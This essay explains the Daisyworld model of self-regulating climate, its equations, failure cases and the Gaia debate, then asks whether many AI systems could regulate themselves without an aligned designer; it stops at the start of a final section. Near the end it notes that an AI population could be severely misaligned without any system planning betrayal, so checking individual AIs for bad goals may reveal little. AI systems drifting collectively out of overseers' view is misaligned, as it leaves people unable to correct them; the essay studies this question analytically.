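# Daisyworld and regulation without a designer in arguments about AI

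## How Daisyworld regulates its temperature

Daisyworld is a mathematical model of an imaginary planet where only black and white daisies grow. Black daisies absorb more sunlight than bare soil does and white daisies reflect more, so the mix of colours changes the planet's temperature, which in turn changes how fast each colour grows. Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, showed that this loop keeps the planet near the best temperature for daisies while its star brightens a great deal, though each daisy only grows where the temperature suits it. The model came out of a dispute over the Gaia hypothesis, the claim that life and its surroundings on Earth form one system that keeps conditions fit for life. It also bears on whether a population of many AI systems could regulate itself when nobody has designed the whole to behave well, and whether a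 planet with advanced machines could form a single self-regulating intelligence.

### Gaia and its first critics

James Lovelock, a British scientist, arrived at the Gaia hypothesis through NASA's search for life on other planets. The atmospheres of Mars and Venus are close to chemical equilibrium, but Earth's air contains both oxygen and methane, which react with each other and stay at their present levels only because living things constantly produce them. In *Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere*, Lovelock and Margulis (1974) noted that the oceans had never frozen over and the mean temperature had never passed 50 °C, although the Sun, on the estimates they used, had brightened by at least 30% since life began. They proposed that living things together act as an "active adaptive control system" that kept the climate within this range.

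Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis meant more by this than life affecting the climate. They argued that something had to sense a bad trend and control the response, and that it was not enough for a process just to happen to oppose the trend. They called the atmosphere a "contrivance" and asked what its methane was for.

Evolutionary biologists could not attribute sensing or purpose to Gaia. In 1981 the molecular biologist W. Ford Doolittle reviewed Lovelock's popular book on Gaia under the title "Is nature really motherly?". In a passage that Meynell and Lopez quote at length in *Gaia*, he argued that neither organisms nor natural selection can plan for the far future. If microbes give off a gas that will steady the climate, the penalty for failing to do so "will not be felt for thousands or millions of years", and long before then mutants that don't make the gas may have replaced those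 that do. Doolittle later recalled that the *New York Review of Books* rejected the piece and that Margulis helped to get it published elsewhere. *1981*, a chapter in Clarke and Dutreuil's (2022) edition of the letters between Lovelock and Margulis, recounts that replies from both ran with the review. It also describes Lovelock's anger later that year because the geochemist H. D. Holland had called Gaia Panglossian.

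Richard Dawkins raised a different objection in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). Animals have good temperature control because ancestors with worse control left fewer descendants. A planet could acquire its controls in the same way only if there were rival planets, most of them dead, and the successful ones sent copies of their life to new worlds. Dawkins doubted that selection within one planet could produce the same result, partly because some organisms would benefit from regulation without contributing to it. Doolittle has since withdrawn his own objection and offers a reply to Dawkins as well. *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia* argues that selection can favour lineages that merely last, so planets would not need to reproduce.

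In the early 1980s, though, the objection still stood. To answer it, Lovelock needed a model of a planet that regulates itself even though every organism on it follows its immediate advantage. Lovelock (1983) presented one in *Gaia as seen through the atmosphere*, with grey cattle grazing on the daisies and growth peaking at 20 °C. "No foresight or planning is required by the daisies", he wrote. Later work builds on the version he published with Andrew Watson, which drops the cattle and changes the temperature at which growth peaks.

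### The equations

Write W for the share of the planet's surface under white daisies, B for the share under black daisies, and x for the bare ground that remains. If all the ground is fertile, x = 1 − W − B. Two equations then give the rate at which each colour's cover changes over time:

dW/dt = W(xβw − γ)

dB/dt = B(xβb − γ)

Here β is a colour's growth rate and γ is the death rate, which Watson and Lovelock set at 0.3 for both colours. New daisies need bare ground, so x multiplies the growth rate. The equation's form comes from models of epidemics. Daisies spread over soil much as an infection spreads through people who have not yet caught it.

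Growth depends only on the local temperature T, in degrees Celsius:

β = 1 − 0.003265(22.5 − T)²

The daisies' growth curve reaches its maximum of 1 at 22.5 °C, the preferred temperature, and falls to zero at 5 °C and 40 °C. Black and white daisies have the same curve, so neither colour tolerates heat or cold better than the other.

The next equation gives the planet's albedo A, the share of incoming light that it reflects, as an average over its three kinds of surface:

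A = xAg + WAw + BAb

Bare ground has an albedo Ag of 0.5, white daisies have an albedo Aw of 0.75, and black daisies have an albedo Ab of 0.25. Albedo then fixes the planet's mean temperature Te, because the planet must radiate as much energy as it absorbs:

σ(Te + 273)⁴ = SL(1 − A)

The left side is the heat the planet radiates, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in SI units). The right side is the sunlight it absorbs, where S is fixed at 917 watts per square metre and L is the star's luminosity relative to a reference value of 1. Daisyworld has no clouds and almost no greenhouse effect, so the equation needs no other terms.

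What remains is the temperature Ti of each kind of patch, whose own albedo is Ai:

(Ti + 273)⁴ = q(A − Ai) + (Te + 273)⁴

A patch darker than the planetary average is warmer than average, and a lighter patch is cooler. The constant q sets how much. At q = 0 heat spreads so well that every patch has the same temperature; at q = SL/σ no heat moves between patches at all. Watson and Lovelock took 2.06 × 10⁹, about an eighth of that upper limit when L is 1. The choice of something in between matters, because regulation by the two colours together collapses at either extreme, as Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008), in *Daisyworld*, a review of the literature on the model, point out. For the temperatures of interest a simpler formula is nearly as good:

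Ti = Te + 20(A − Ai)

On a planet of albedo 0.5, black patches are 5 degrees warmer than the average and white patches 5 degrees cooler. Oddly, the formula applies even to a single seed, which would have to be 5 degrees warmer or cooler than the soil around it, as Dyke (2009) observes in *The Daisyworld Control System*, a doctoral thesis on how the model works. The mathematician Peter Saunders defended the formula by supposing that black seeds tend to lie in warm places and white seeds in cool ones. That may be fair, but it adds geography to a model that was specified without any.

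### Why the local temperatures never move

Suppose that both colours survive and that their cover has stopped changing. W and B are not zero, so the brackets in the two growth equations must be:

xβw = γ and xβb = γ

Both colours share the same bare ground x and the same death rate γ. Their growth rates must therefore be equal. But black patches are always warmer than white ones, and a symmetrical hump has the same height at two different temperatures only if they lie equally far on either side of its peak:

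Tb − 22.5 = 22.5 − Tw

The simpler temperature formula supplies the gap between them:

Tb − Tw = 20(Aw − Ab) = 20 × 0.5 = 10

Black daisies are at 27.5 °C and white daisies at 17.5 °C. At either temperature, the growth curve gives a growth rate of β = 1 − 0.003265 × 5² = 0.918. Bare ground therefore covers x = 0.3/0.918, or 32.7% of the planet, and daisies cover the other 67.3%.

The luminosity L does not appear in this derivation, so as long as both colours survive, a brighter star can change only how the area under daisies is divided between black and white. The total area and the temperatures of the black and white patches stay the same.

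The algebra assumes that the planet settles into such a state. Watson and Lovelock mostly relied on a computer here. They held L fixed, ran the equations until nothing changed, then raised L a little and ran them again. In a later analysis, summarised by Wood and colleagues, DeGregorio and colleagues proved that only one state has both colours alive and that the planet returns to it after a small disturbance.

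Suppose the star suddenly brightens, warming every patch by 1 °C. Black daisies were already warmer than the temperature at which daisies grow fastest. At 28.5 °C their growth rate drops to 0.882, growth no longer makes up for deaths, and their cover shrinks by about 1.2% per unit of time. White daisies were cooler than that temperature. At 18.5 °C their growth rate rises to 0.948, and their cover expands by about 1% per unit of time. The planet whitens, reflects more light and cools, and the shift continues until the two growth rates are equal again. This is negative feedback, a loop in which a change sets off effects that oppose it, and here it operates entirely through individual daisies growing and dying in place.

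### The planet under a brightening star

At L = 1, with the black patches' temperature known, the heat balance and the full equation for local temperature leave only the planet's albedo unknown, and it works out to 0.53. The albedos of black and white daisies are equally far from that of bare ground, so A = 0.5 + 0.25(W − B), and white cover must exceed black cover by 12.7 percentage points. The two add up to 67.3%, so white daisies cover 40% of the planet and black daisies cover 27%. The same steps at a dimmer and a brighter setting give the other rows.

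| Luminosity L | Bare planet | Planet with daisies | Albedo | White cover | Black cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.6 °C | 24.7 °C | 0.39 | 12% | 55% |
| 1.0 | 26.9 °C | 22.0 °C | 0.53 | 40% | 27% |
| 1.2 | 40.9 °C | 20.2 °C | 0.62 | 57% | 10% |

The star brightens by 50% between the first and last rows of the table. Over that range, a planet without daisies warms by 30 degrees, while the planet with daisies cools by 4.5 degrees.

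Surprisingly, the planet cools as its star brightens. This follows from the fixed local temperatures. Daisyworld has three kinds of patch: black at 27.5 °C, white at 17.5 °C, and bare ground, which is at 22.5 °C by the same formula. The planet's temperature is close to their average by area, or 22.5 + 5(B − W), where B and W are the fractions of the surface covered by black and white patches. This reproduces the table to within 0.2 degrees. When the star brightens, the three temperatures stay the same, but cool white patches replace warm black ones, so the average falls.

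Daisyworld can regulate its temperature without this quirk. Dyke traces the quirk to the formula for local temperatures, which makes the temperature difference between a patch and the planet depend only on albedo. He replaced the formula with an explicit flow of heat between a box of black daisies and a box of white ones, and the planet stayed at exactly 22.5 °C for as long as both colours lived. When he also stopped the two colours competing for a shared resource, the temperature rose as the star brightened, but more slowly than on a lifeless planet.

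### Reins instead of a thermostat

A household thermostat stores a target temperature (the set point), measures the room's temperature, compares the two and switches the heating on or off. Daisyworld has no part that does any of these things. Watson and Lovelock stressed that the daisies bring their local temperatures back to fixed values although "no physically real reference temperature exists within the system".

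The growth equation includes 22.5 °C as the temperature at which daisies grow fastest, but this is a property of the daisies, not a set point for the planet. Nothing in the model measures the planet's distance from 22.5 °C or acts to reduce it. The mean temperature drifts from above 22.5 °C to below it as the star brightens, and at steady state no daisy of either colour lives at that temperature. The daisies' growth keeps the temperature away from the two ends of the range in which they can live. Dyke compares this to a drunk academic in a corridor who pushes off whichever wall is nearer and so walks roughly down the middle without aiming for it.

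Engineers and physiologists call such an arrangement rein control. A rein can pull but cannot push, so steering a horse takes two. Manfred Clynes introduced the idea in 1969 to describe how the body keeps quantities such as its core temperature steady, and Saunders and others later applied it to Daisyworld. Black daisies can only warm the planet relative to bare soil, and white daisies can only cool it. Either colour alone gives some regulation in one direction, as a heater does in a house where it is always colder outside, but regulation in both directions requires both colours.

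Daisyworld's reins also interfere with each other because both colours of daisy need the same bare ground. When white daisies gain a hectare, black daisies lose one, so total cover stays at 67.3% while the proportions change. Wood and colleagues call this antagonistic rein control. Competition between the daisies therefore helps regulate the temperature, and in Dyke's two-box version it holds the planet at exactly 22.5 °C.

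### Where regulation fails

Black and white daisies can regulate the temperature together only over a limited range of solar luminosity (L). Solving the equations for the points at which one colour's share falls to zero shows that they coexist from about L = 0.74 to L = 1.36. Wood and colleagues give 0.75 to 1.38, from Saunders's exact solution. Above the upper limit, only white daisies are left to regulate the temperature.

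White daisies alone can regulate the temperature for a while. As the sun brightens, their patches warm from 17.5 °C towards 22.5 °C, which speeds their growth, and white cover rises to its maximum of 70%. Above 22.5 °C the feedback changes from negative to positive, because extra warmth now slows growth, which reduces white cover and lets the planet warm further. At a luminosity of about L = 1.56, this warming runs away and the daisies die out. White cover is not an obvious warning sign, since it is still 64% just before the collapse, when the planet is at 31 °C. Just afterwards the planet is bare and its temperature is 62 °C.

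Dimming the star slightly does not bring the daisies back. A few seeds cannot cool a bare planet, and patches of white daisies stay too hot for growth to outpace death until L falls to about 1.21. Between 1.21 and 1.56, therefore, the planet can be either mild and covered in white daisies or scorched and bare, depending on its history, which is called hysteresis. The same effect occurs over a smaller range at the cold end. Black daisies first spread at about L = 0.71, abruptly warming the planet from 2 °C to 23 °C, but once established they can survive down to about 0.62.

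The daisies' effect on temperature considerably widens the range of solar luminosity (L) in which they can live. Grey daisies with the same albedo as the soil, which cannot affect the temperature, would live only between about L = 0.77 and L = 1.14. But when luminosity rises past the daisies' upper limit, they die out abruptly. *The Circular Logic of Gaia* (2015) even defines Gaian regulation in terms of fragile hysteresis loops. Dyke and Inman Harvey found, in a simplified version of the model, that letting daisies grow in a wider range of temperatures may narrow the range of luminosity over which they regulate, because daisies whose colour pushes the temperature the wrong way survive for longer. Watson and Lovelock noted that the die-off would be less abrupt on a round planet, since white daisies could survive near the poles after the tropics had become too hot for them.

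### What Watson and Lovelock claimed

Watson and Lovelock warned that they were describing "a fictional world" built to display one property clearly, and they called any extrapolation to Earth "rather tenuous". They did think the hump-shaped growth curve was general, since all living things grow best at some middle temperature and worse on either side of it. From this they argued that life which affects temperature at all, in either direction, will tend to stabilise it. They also tried a case in which clouds form over the black daisies and make them cool the planet, and still found regulation.

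Watson and Lovelock speculated about one mechanism that may have helped regulate Earth's temperature. If living things on balance remove carbon dioxide from the air, and cold limits how much life there is, then a cooler planet would have larger barren regions near the poles and less life overall. Less life would remove less carbon dioxide, so the gas would build up and warm the planet again.

Daisyworld answers the critics of 1981 and 1982 because it regulates its temperature even though it is a single planet with no rivals and its organisms respond only to present conditions. It also undercuts Lovelock and Margulis's insistence in 1974 that regulation needs a system able to sense a bad trend, since the daisies regulate the temperature without sensing any trend. Doolittle is still unimpressed, and in a 2024 book called the regulation "baked in". Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia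 Need to Be Darwinized?*, reply that the model was meant to show that regulation can emerge at all when life and its environment affect each other, which was then in doubt.

Both points seem right. Wood and colleagues make Doolittle's point precise by noting that a daisy changes the temperature of its own patch and of the planet in the same direction. A white daisy in a hot spell cools both itself and the planet. Selection for traits that benefit the individual therefore automatically benefits the planet too, a match that Wood and colleagues consider uncommon in the real world.

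## What breaks the regulation, and whether Earth has it

Daisyworld relies on the special assumption that a daisy changes the temperature of its own patch and of the planet in the same direction. It also relies on a less discussed assumption that every daisy prefers the same temperature. Researchers have relaxed both assumptions since 1983 and found that regulation depends more on the shared preference.

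### Grey daisies

Dawkins worried about cheats, organisms that benefit from regulation without contributing to it. In Daisyworld, making pigment might take energy, so a daisy that made none could grow faster in a climate that coloured daisies maintain. Lovelock tested this in 1992 by adding grey daisies with a higher growth rate. Wood and colleagues report that the planet regulated its temperature about as well as before. Lansing and colleagues found in 1998 that grey daisies with no growth advantage have much the same effect.

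The original model's local temperatures explain why. Where black and white daisies share the planet, bare soil is at 22.5 °C, the best temperature for growth. A grey daisy with the soil's albedo is at the same temperature, so grey daisies do displace the black and white ones. But then nothing keeps the planet's temperature steady, and it rises as the star brightens. Once grey patches pass 25 °C, white daisies, which are 5 degrees cooler, grow faster than grey ones and start to spread. Grey and white daisies then regulate the temperature together, with grey patches at 25 °C and white patches at 20 °C. Black daisies return in the same way when grey patches fall below 20 °C. Grey daisies are alone on the planet only between about L = 0.91 and L = 0.98, where a bare planet would be at a comfortable temperature for daisies anyway.

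In *Daisyworld revisited*, Lenton and Lovelock (2001) recorded the range of luminosity over which daisies survive as the star brightens, for several versions of the model. They also made the star flicker slightly and compared the resulting temperature swings with those of a lifeless planet. The last column below is calculated from their averages.

| Version | Range of L with life | Lifeless planet's swing ÷ this planet's swing |
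|---|---|---|
| Daisies that cannot affect temperature | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| Black and white daisies | 0.82 | 4.9 |
| Black, white and grey daisies | 0.82 | 6.0 |
| Preferred temperature adapts, within limits | 1.81 | 1.4 |

By this measure the cheats slightly improve regulation. Lovelock (2003) wrote that it was "easy to show" that Daisyworld tolerates them, which is partly because grey daisies are a weak test. Wood and colleagues point out that Daisyworld involves no altruism, since a daisy's colour benefits the daisy itself whether or not it benefits others. On a hot planet, a white daisy does better than a grey one. Dawkins's worry applies where regulating the climate harms an organism more than it helps, and grey daisies never create that situation.

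### An invader that likes heat

In 1991 Keeling added a plant called kudzu, after the invasive vine. It has the same albedo as the black daisies, but its growth peaks at 33 °C instead of 22.5 °C. With these growth curves, kudzu outgrows black daisies on any patch hotter than 27.75 °C, and black patches are already at about 27.5 °C.

Kudzu wiped out the black daisies at luminosities where they would normally have dominated. It then warmed the planet until the white daisies died too, at a luminosity they would otherwise have survived. Kudzu alone could barely regulate the temperature, and eventually all life disappeared.

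The difference is the direction of the feedback. Extra warmth slows the growth of black daisies, but it speeds the growth of kudzu until kudzu patches reach 33 °C, and more kudzu means more warmth. Kudzu satisfies the special assumption, since it warms both its patch and the planet. Regulation fails because the climate that suits kudzu kills its neighbours.

### When preferences evolve

In 1998, Robertson and Robinson let the daisies' preferred temperature shift towards whatever temperature they were living in. Even a slow shift tended to destroy regulation. As the star brightened, black daisies adapted to the heat, so white daisies never replaced them.

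Lenton and Lovelock replied in 2000 that this allowed life to flourish near absolute zero. They multiplied the growth rate by a second factor:

β = [1 − k(T − P)²] × [1 − k′(P − C)²]

Here T is the local temperature, P is the temperature the daisy currently prefers, and C is the temperature at which the underlying chemistry works best. The constants k and k′ set how steeply growth falls. A daisy can still adapt by shifting P, but the further P moves from C, the more slowly the daisy grows, even when T equals P. Lovelock later defended the limit by arguing that "chemistry, not biology, sets its constants".

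With this limit, a little regulation returns, as the table shows. Daisies survive over more than twice the original range of luminosity, but a lifeless planet's temperature varies only 1.4 times as much as their planet's, compared with 4.9 times in the original model. The daisies last longer mainly because they tolerate a wider range of temperatures. Wood and colleagues add that organisms able to adapt without limit have no need to regulate anything, so Robertson and Robinson's result is unsurprising. That is fair, but it also means Daisyworld applies only to conditions that life cannot easily adapt to.

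Robertson and Robinson had also let preferences evolve while colours stayed fixed. In 2005, Williams and Noble let both evolve and found that the outcome depends on which changes faster. If colour mutates much more slowly than preference, the right colours do not appear in time and regulation fails. If colour mutates fast enough, regulation returns. At still higher rates, the planet holds one temperature for a while, regulation collapses as the star brightens, and the planet then settles at a higher temperature with daisies that prefer it.

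A 2006 model by Andrew Wood and others, in which both traits evolve within bounds on a two-dimensional grid, produced a cycle of crashes and recoveries instead. When daisies are plentiful, growth is limited mainly by space, and a dark daisy that has evolved to like heat can take space from its neighbours even though it makes the planet worse for every daisy, including itself. These cheats multiply until the whole population crashes. Daisies survive in a few areas that happen to contain no cheats and spread out from there, the climate recovers, and new cheats appear. Each cycle takes hundreds of daisy generations. Life survives throughout, over a range of sunlight, but the temperature is not steady. Wood and his co-authors suspected that a richer ecosystem would do better, but they could not test this with a single species.

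### Clouds, delays and deserts

Relaxing the other assumption does less harm to regulation. In Watson and Lovelock's cloud variant, warm air rising over black daisies forms white clouds, so black daisies warm their own patches but cool the planet. Wood and colleagues describe how the planet then stays below 22.5 °C, the best temperature for daisy growth. The warmer black patches always have the advantage there, and the white daisies die out. Regulation survives because a brighter star makes the black daisies grow faster, which produces more cloud. A planet can therefore regulate itself without settling at the conditions that suit its inhabitants best.

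DeGregorio and colleagues made daisy growth depend on past temperatures instead of present ones. In their model, the temperature begins to oscillate once the delay reaches roughly the time the daisy population takes to turn over, and longer delays can make the oscillation permanent.

Regulation also depends on daisies competing across the whole planet. In 1997, von Bloh and colleagues built a grid version in which the daisies' shade mutates, and it holds the temperature almost perfectly steady. They then made randomly chosen cells barren. Regulation hardly suffered until about 41% of the cells were barren, when the barren ground joins up and cuts the vegetation into islands. Daisies on different islands can no longer compete, and regulation progressively breaks down.

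### Kirchner's case against Gaia

A model planet that regulates itself is no evidence that Earth does. James Kirchner, an earth scientist at Berkeley, has pressed this point since the 1980s. In *The Gaia Hypothesis* (2003), he argues that the hypothesis is too flexible to test and that its specific predictions are often wrong. He lists definitions from three decades, ranging from the claim that climate is held at an optimum "by and for the biosphere" to the claim that Earth merely stays habitable. He warns that a search for supporting examples will "always succeed" if people can keep reinterpreting the theory or the data.

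His main evidence concerns carbon dioxide. By the time he wrote, human emissions had raised its concentration by 35%, from about 275 to 370 parts per million. Life on land had responded by taking up an extra 2 or 3 billion tonnes of carbon a year, only about 2% of the 120 billion tonnes that plants absorb annually. The ocean's uptake, which is mostly chemical, had also risen by about 2%. Adjustments of 3 to 4% in these natural flows would have prevented the rise.

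Kirchner also cites the Vostok ice core from Antarctica. It records carbon dioxide, methane and dimethyl sulphide, a gas from plankton that helps clouds form. The core suggests that all three gases made cold periods colder and warm periods warmer, whereas scientists had proposed in 1987 that dimethyl sulphide acts as a thermostat.

We can't infer much about regulation over millions of years from a few decades of emissions, and Kirchner limits the carbon dioxide argument to human timescales. Over longer periods, he notes that temperature and carbon dioxide have peaked together for 300 million years, as though the thermostat were connected backwards. This is weaker evidence, because if volcanoes release the gas and the gas warms the planet, the two will rise together even while a working thermostat limits the rise.

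Kirchner also argues that the theory contradicts itself. Organisms that improve their surroundings will multiply and improve them further, which is positive feedback, so life cannot both improve its environment and stabilise it. Daisyworld suggests how life can do both. At L = 1.2, daisies have cooled the planet from 41 °C to 20 °C, which keeps them alive. But white patches are at 17.5 °C, so more white daisies would cool them further and slow their growth. Stability depends only on the effect of adding more white daisies, which is harmful to them here even though their total effect is beneficial.

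### Selection without reproduction

Doolittle now answers Dawkins with the idea that selection can favour things that merely last. Arthur and Wilkinson distinguish two forms of it. In selection by survival, many planets start out with life, and life lasts on those it happens to keep habitable. This explains why observers find themselves on such a planet, but it does not make such planets common. In sequential selection, which happens on a single planet, life that ruins its surroundings collapses and something else replaces it, repeatedly, until a lasting arrangement arises.

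Arthur and Nicholson (2019) argue in *Selection Principles for Gaia* that each collapse of a planet's ecosystem leaves survivors, such as dormant microbes or species in sheltered places. The next ecosystem therefore starts with a larger pool of species than the last one did and is likely to be more diverse and more stable. They call this trend Entropic Gaia because it is a statistical tendency. Any one planet's history can still include disasters.

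*A Gaian Habitable Zone* (2023) later tested the idea on temperature. In its simulation, every species helps or harms others by random amounts, and each also warms or cools the planet by a random amount. Long calm periods end in sudden upheavals that replace the dominant species. All species do best at a temperature of 100 in the model's units, and a lifeless planet would be at 105. Over 100,000 generations, about 9% of the simulated planets lost all life, compared with 3% when the lifeless temperature was 100. Among the survivors, the share at or below 100 kept growing. The deaths of badly regulated planets cannot fully explain this growth, because some planets had switched from a hot state to a cooler one.

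This is regulation without Daisyworld's special assumption. A species that cools the planet gains no advantage over the others, because all species share one temperature. But Arthur and Nicholson gave every species the same fixed preference, so that any improvement had to come from life changing the climate rather than adapting to it. Their result therefore does not answer the kudzu objection or Robertson and Robinson's.

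In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) responds to the objection that Gaia cannot adapt by selection because there is only one. He argues that a single system can adapt if it varies at random, if some of its states last longer than others, and if each state tends to last about as long as the ones just before it. He compares this to opening a combination lock with 23 lettered wheels. Trying one random combination per second would take about 10²⁵ years, but only about ten minutes if each correct letter could be kept. A population of one is therefore no barrier in principle, but this arithmetic cannot settle whether Earth keeps its adaptations through mass extinctions, which is a question about Earth's history.

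### An Earth without life

All of these arguments assume that Earth's long habitability needs a biological explanation. Gilbert-Janizek, Barnes and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies* by simulating the planet's core, mantle, crust, ocean and climate with no life.

Rock weathering regulates the simulated planet's temperature. Carbon dioxide dissolved in rain reacts with silicate minerals, and the carbon ends up in rock on the sea floor. Moving plates carry it down into the mantle, and volcanoes eventually return it to the air. Warmth speeds up the weathering, which removes carbon dioxide and cools the planet. Over 4.5 billion years, the sunlight reaching the planet rose from 943 to 1,370 watts per square metre, but after a brief early adjustment its average temperature stayed between 12 and 24 °C. At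 the end of the simulation, 17 of 19 properties matched those of the pre-industrial Earth within measurement error, and the other two, both concerning ocean chemistry, came close.

Some of that agreement was built in. The team fitted 16 properties of the planet's interior to present-day measurements and adjusted the clouds until the final temperature was correct, so that temperature is not a prediction. The adjustment left clouds over only 8% of the planet, compared with about 67% in reality. The narrow temperature range earlier in the simulation is more informative, though the simulated planet was often several degrees colder than geological evidence suggests Earth was.

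The result counts against what Kirchner in 1989 called strong Gaia, the claim that life's interactions with its surroundings are the main thing stabilising the climate. It also weakens Lovelock and Margulis's original argument, which relied on the climate staying steady as the Sun brightened, because a lifeless planet could have had a steady climate too. As Gilbert-Janizek and colleagues acknowledge, the result is consistent with weak Gaia, the claim that life merely adds some stability. They cite simulations in which microbes keep planets from becoming uninhabitable and help them withstand gradual climate change. The result is also consistent with life controlling the make-up of the air, since their lifeless Earth has almost no oxygen or methane. Daisyworld still shows that regulation without a designer is possible.

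The largest open question is how fast rock would weather without life. Lenton and Lovelock estimated that removing the organisms that speed up weathering and brighten clouds would warm Earth by 25 to 60 °C, enough to kill most complex life, though they acknowledged that other feedbacks might reduce the warming. The 2026 model is no help in checking this estimate, because its weathering rates come from the living Earth. Field estimates of how much life speeds up weathering differ by a factor of nearly a hundred, and Earth has no truly lifeless ground for comparison.

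## Whether many AI systems could regulate themselves without an aligned designer

Daisyworld can be relevant to AI even if Earth does not resemble it, because the question here is whether a system can regulate itself when no part of it understands the whole. A well-known theorem from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, seems to rule that out.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a system that produces events S and a regulator that responds with events R, which together determine an outcome Z. At an airport, S would include aircraft positions and remaining fuel, and R would be what happens in the control tower. The best regulators make the outcome vary as little as possible, as measured by its entropy. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of these regulators gives one fixed response to each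 event in S, so there is a mapping from S to R.

The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes responds differently to the same situation, with different outcomes. Shifting the odds towards whichever outcome is already more common overall would make the outcomes less varied, so this regulator was not one of the best. So all of a best regulator's responses to a given situation lead to the same outcome. It can drop all but one of them without changing the outcome, which leaves a mapping from situations to responses.

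Conant and Ashby called this mapping a model, and concluded that regulating a complex system requires making one. That is a strong conclusion to draw from the proof. They conceded that other regulators might do equally well without being models, though these would be "unnecessarily complex". Most people also mean more by a model than a rule that pairs situations with responses. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* quotes the researcher John Wentworth, who considers the claim "simply false" if modelling means reconstructing a system's variables from information about them.

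Daisyworld regulates temperature well and is consistent with Conant and Ashby's theorem that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. No single daisy contains any information about the star, but the population as a whole meets their definition of a model. While both colours survive, each luminosity corresponds to exactly one mix of daisies, so someone who could see only the flowers could work out how bright the star was.

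Two recent papers apply information theory and cybernetics to Daisyworld. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) found that simulated planets stayed habitable when the daisies turned correlations within their environment into correlations between the environment and themselves. The latter correlations were redundant, meaning that the two colours of daisy carried overlapping information. In *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) call Daisyworld a "candidate good regulator world model". A world model is an AI system's compressed internal picture of its surroundings, which it can use for prediction. The paper's one-paragraph case for Daisyworld describes how feedback holds the planet in a stable state. This shows that Daisyworld regulates itself, but not that it has a world model, because nothing in it makes predictions.

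In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues let an observer decide which part of the world to treat as the agent and which joint states of agent and environment count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good joint states that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then treat each state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that accompany it in that set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always update consistently as the agent acts and senses. Every good regulator therefore has a model, but the observer supplies it, and it may be trivial. A doorstop, for example, has only one state, so its "belief" never changes. Daisyworld falls somewhere between a doorstop and a detective, because its mix of colours changes with the star's brightness but the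 daisies don't look for evidence as a detective does.

So the theorem gives no reason to think that a population of AI systems would need a planner who understood it. Virgo and colleagues' definition raises a different worry, because the observer also chooses which states are good. *Selection vs Control*, an essay on what counts as an optimiser, notes that a plant achieves complicated ends although no part of it represents a target, and warns that such a system could be severely misaligned without planning a betrayal. Searching each AI for bad goals might therefore reveal little about where the population is heading.

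### Cable cars that follow a light

Engineers can apply Daisyworld's principle to systems other than planets. In *Homeostasis and rein control* (2004), Harvey reduced the model to a hump-shaped response combined with feedback and applied it to active perception. A year later, he and James Dyke simulated a pair of cable cars that follow a light. Dyke describes the simulation in his thesis.

The cars sit in a valley 100 units wide, joined by a spring. Each has a solar panel that powers a motor, and the motor can only wind the car uphill, left for the left car and right for the right car. Gravity pulls a car back harder the higher it climbs. The panel gives the most power when the light is directly overhead and less when it is off to either side.

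Neither car has an instruction to follow the light. Suppose the left car is partway up its slope and the light is slightly to its right. If the light moves further right, the panel gives less power and gravity pulls the car down the slope after it. If the light moves left, the panel gives more power and the car climbs. The right car does the same in mirror image. As the light swung between positions 28 and 72, one car stayed on each side of it.

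Dyke matches the motors' output to daisy cover, the light's position to the star's luminosity, and the spring to the flow of heat between warm and cool patches. The cars also show hysteresis. They stay still until the light comes within range of a panel, but can then follow it back through positions where it would not have started them. Dyke also describes a model of blood sugar by Peter Saunders and others in which two hormones act as opposed reins. If one rein fails, blood sugar settles near one edge of its range, as it does in diabetes.

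"Without a designer" can mean that nothing controls the system as it runs, or that nobody arranged its parts. The cars have no controller, but Dyke and Harvey chose the slopes, the spring and the direction in which each motor pulls. If both motors had pulled left, the cars could not have kept the light between them. In the case of blood sugar, evolution made the arrangement. A population of AI systems would also need a suitable arrangement, which would have to come from a designer or from some other process, such as evolution.

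### The inference and who makes it

The argument from daisies to AI runs as follows:

1. Daisyworld stays fit for its inhabitants although none of them aims at this and nothing directs the whole.
2. A population of AI systems is similar in the ways that matter. It has many parts, each of which spreads where conditions suit it, and together they change those conditions.
3. Such a population might therefore settle into a state that people can tolerate, even if nobody has aligned the whole.

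Few people explicitly argue that many AI systems could regulate themselves without an aligned designer. The clearest version of the argument is in Orange Pill Cycle's *James Lovelock — On AI*, which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in imitation of Lovelock, who had died in 2022. After explaining Daisyworld, it suggests that billions of human and artificial agents pursuing their own purposes may produce "a cognitive homeostasis that no individual agent designed", but also that this regulation might be too weak for the speed and scale of AI. The project's wiki entry on Daisyworld extends the logic to markets and AI, but raises the question of whether the analogy holds when the parts can model the system they belong to.

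Other writers make related arguments without using Daisyworld. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl compares superintelligence to Gaia as a collective system that regulates itself. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that complex adaptive systems tend towards cooperation and that defection is an exception, like cancer in a body. But the essay mostly argues that a single superintelligence trained on human writing would be benevolent. That is nearly the reverse of the Daisyworld argument, which is interesting because it does not require the parts to have good values.

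Experimental evidence supports the idea that AI populations can produce order by themselves. *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) put large numbers of learning agents in a simulated world of predators and prey. The two populations followed the pattern that ecologists' equations give for animals, although no one imposed it. This kind of order can still be bad for some of the agents, since the cycle depends on predators killing prey.

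### What would have to carry over

Daisy models regulate temperature only under certain conditions, and the second premise can be tested against those conditions. The models contain no AI, so any counterparts to the conditions among AI systems are conjecture.

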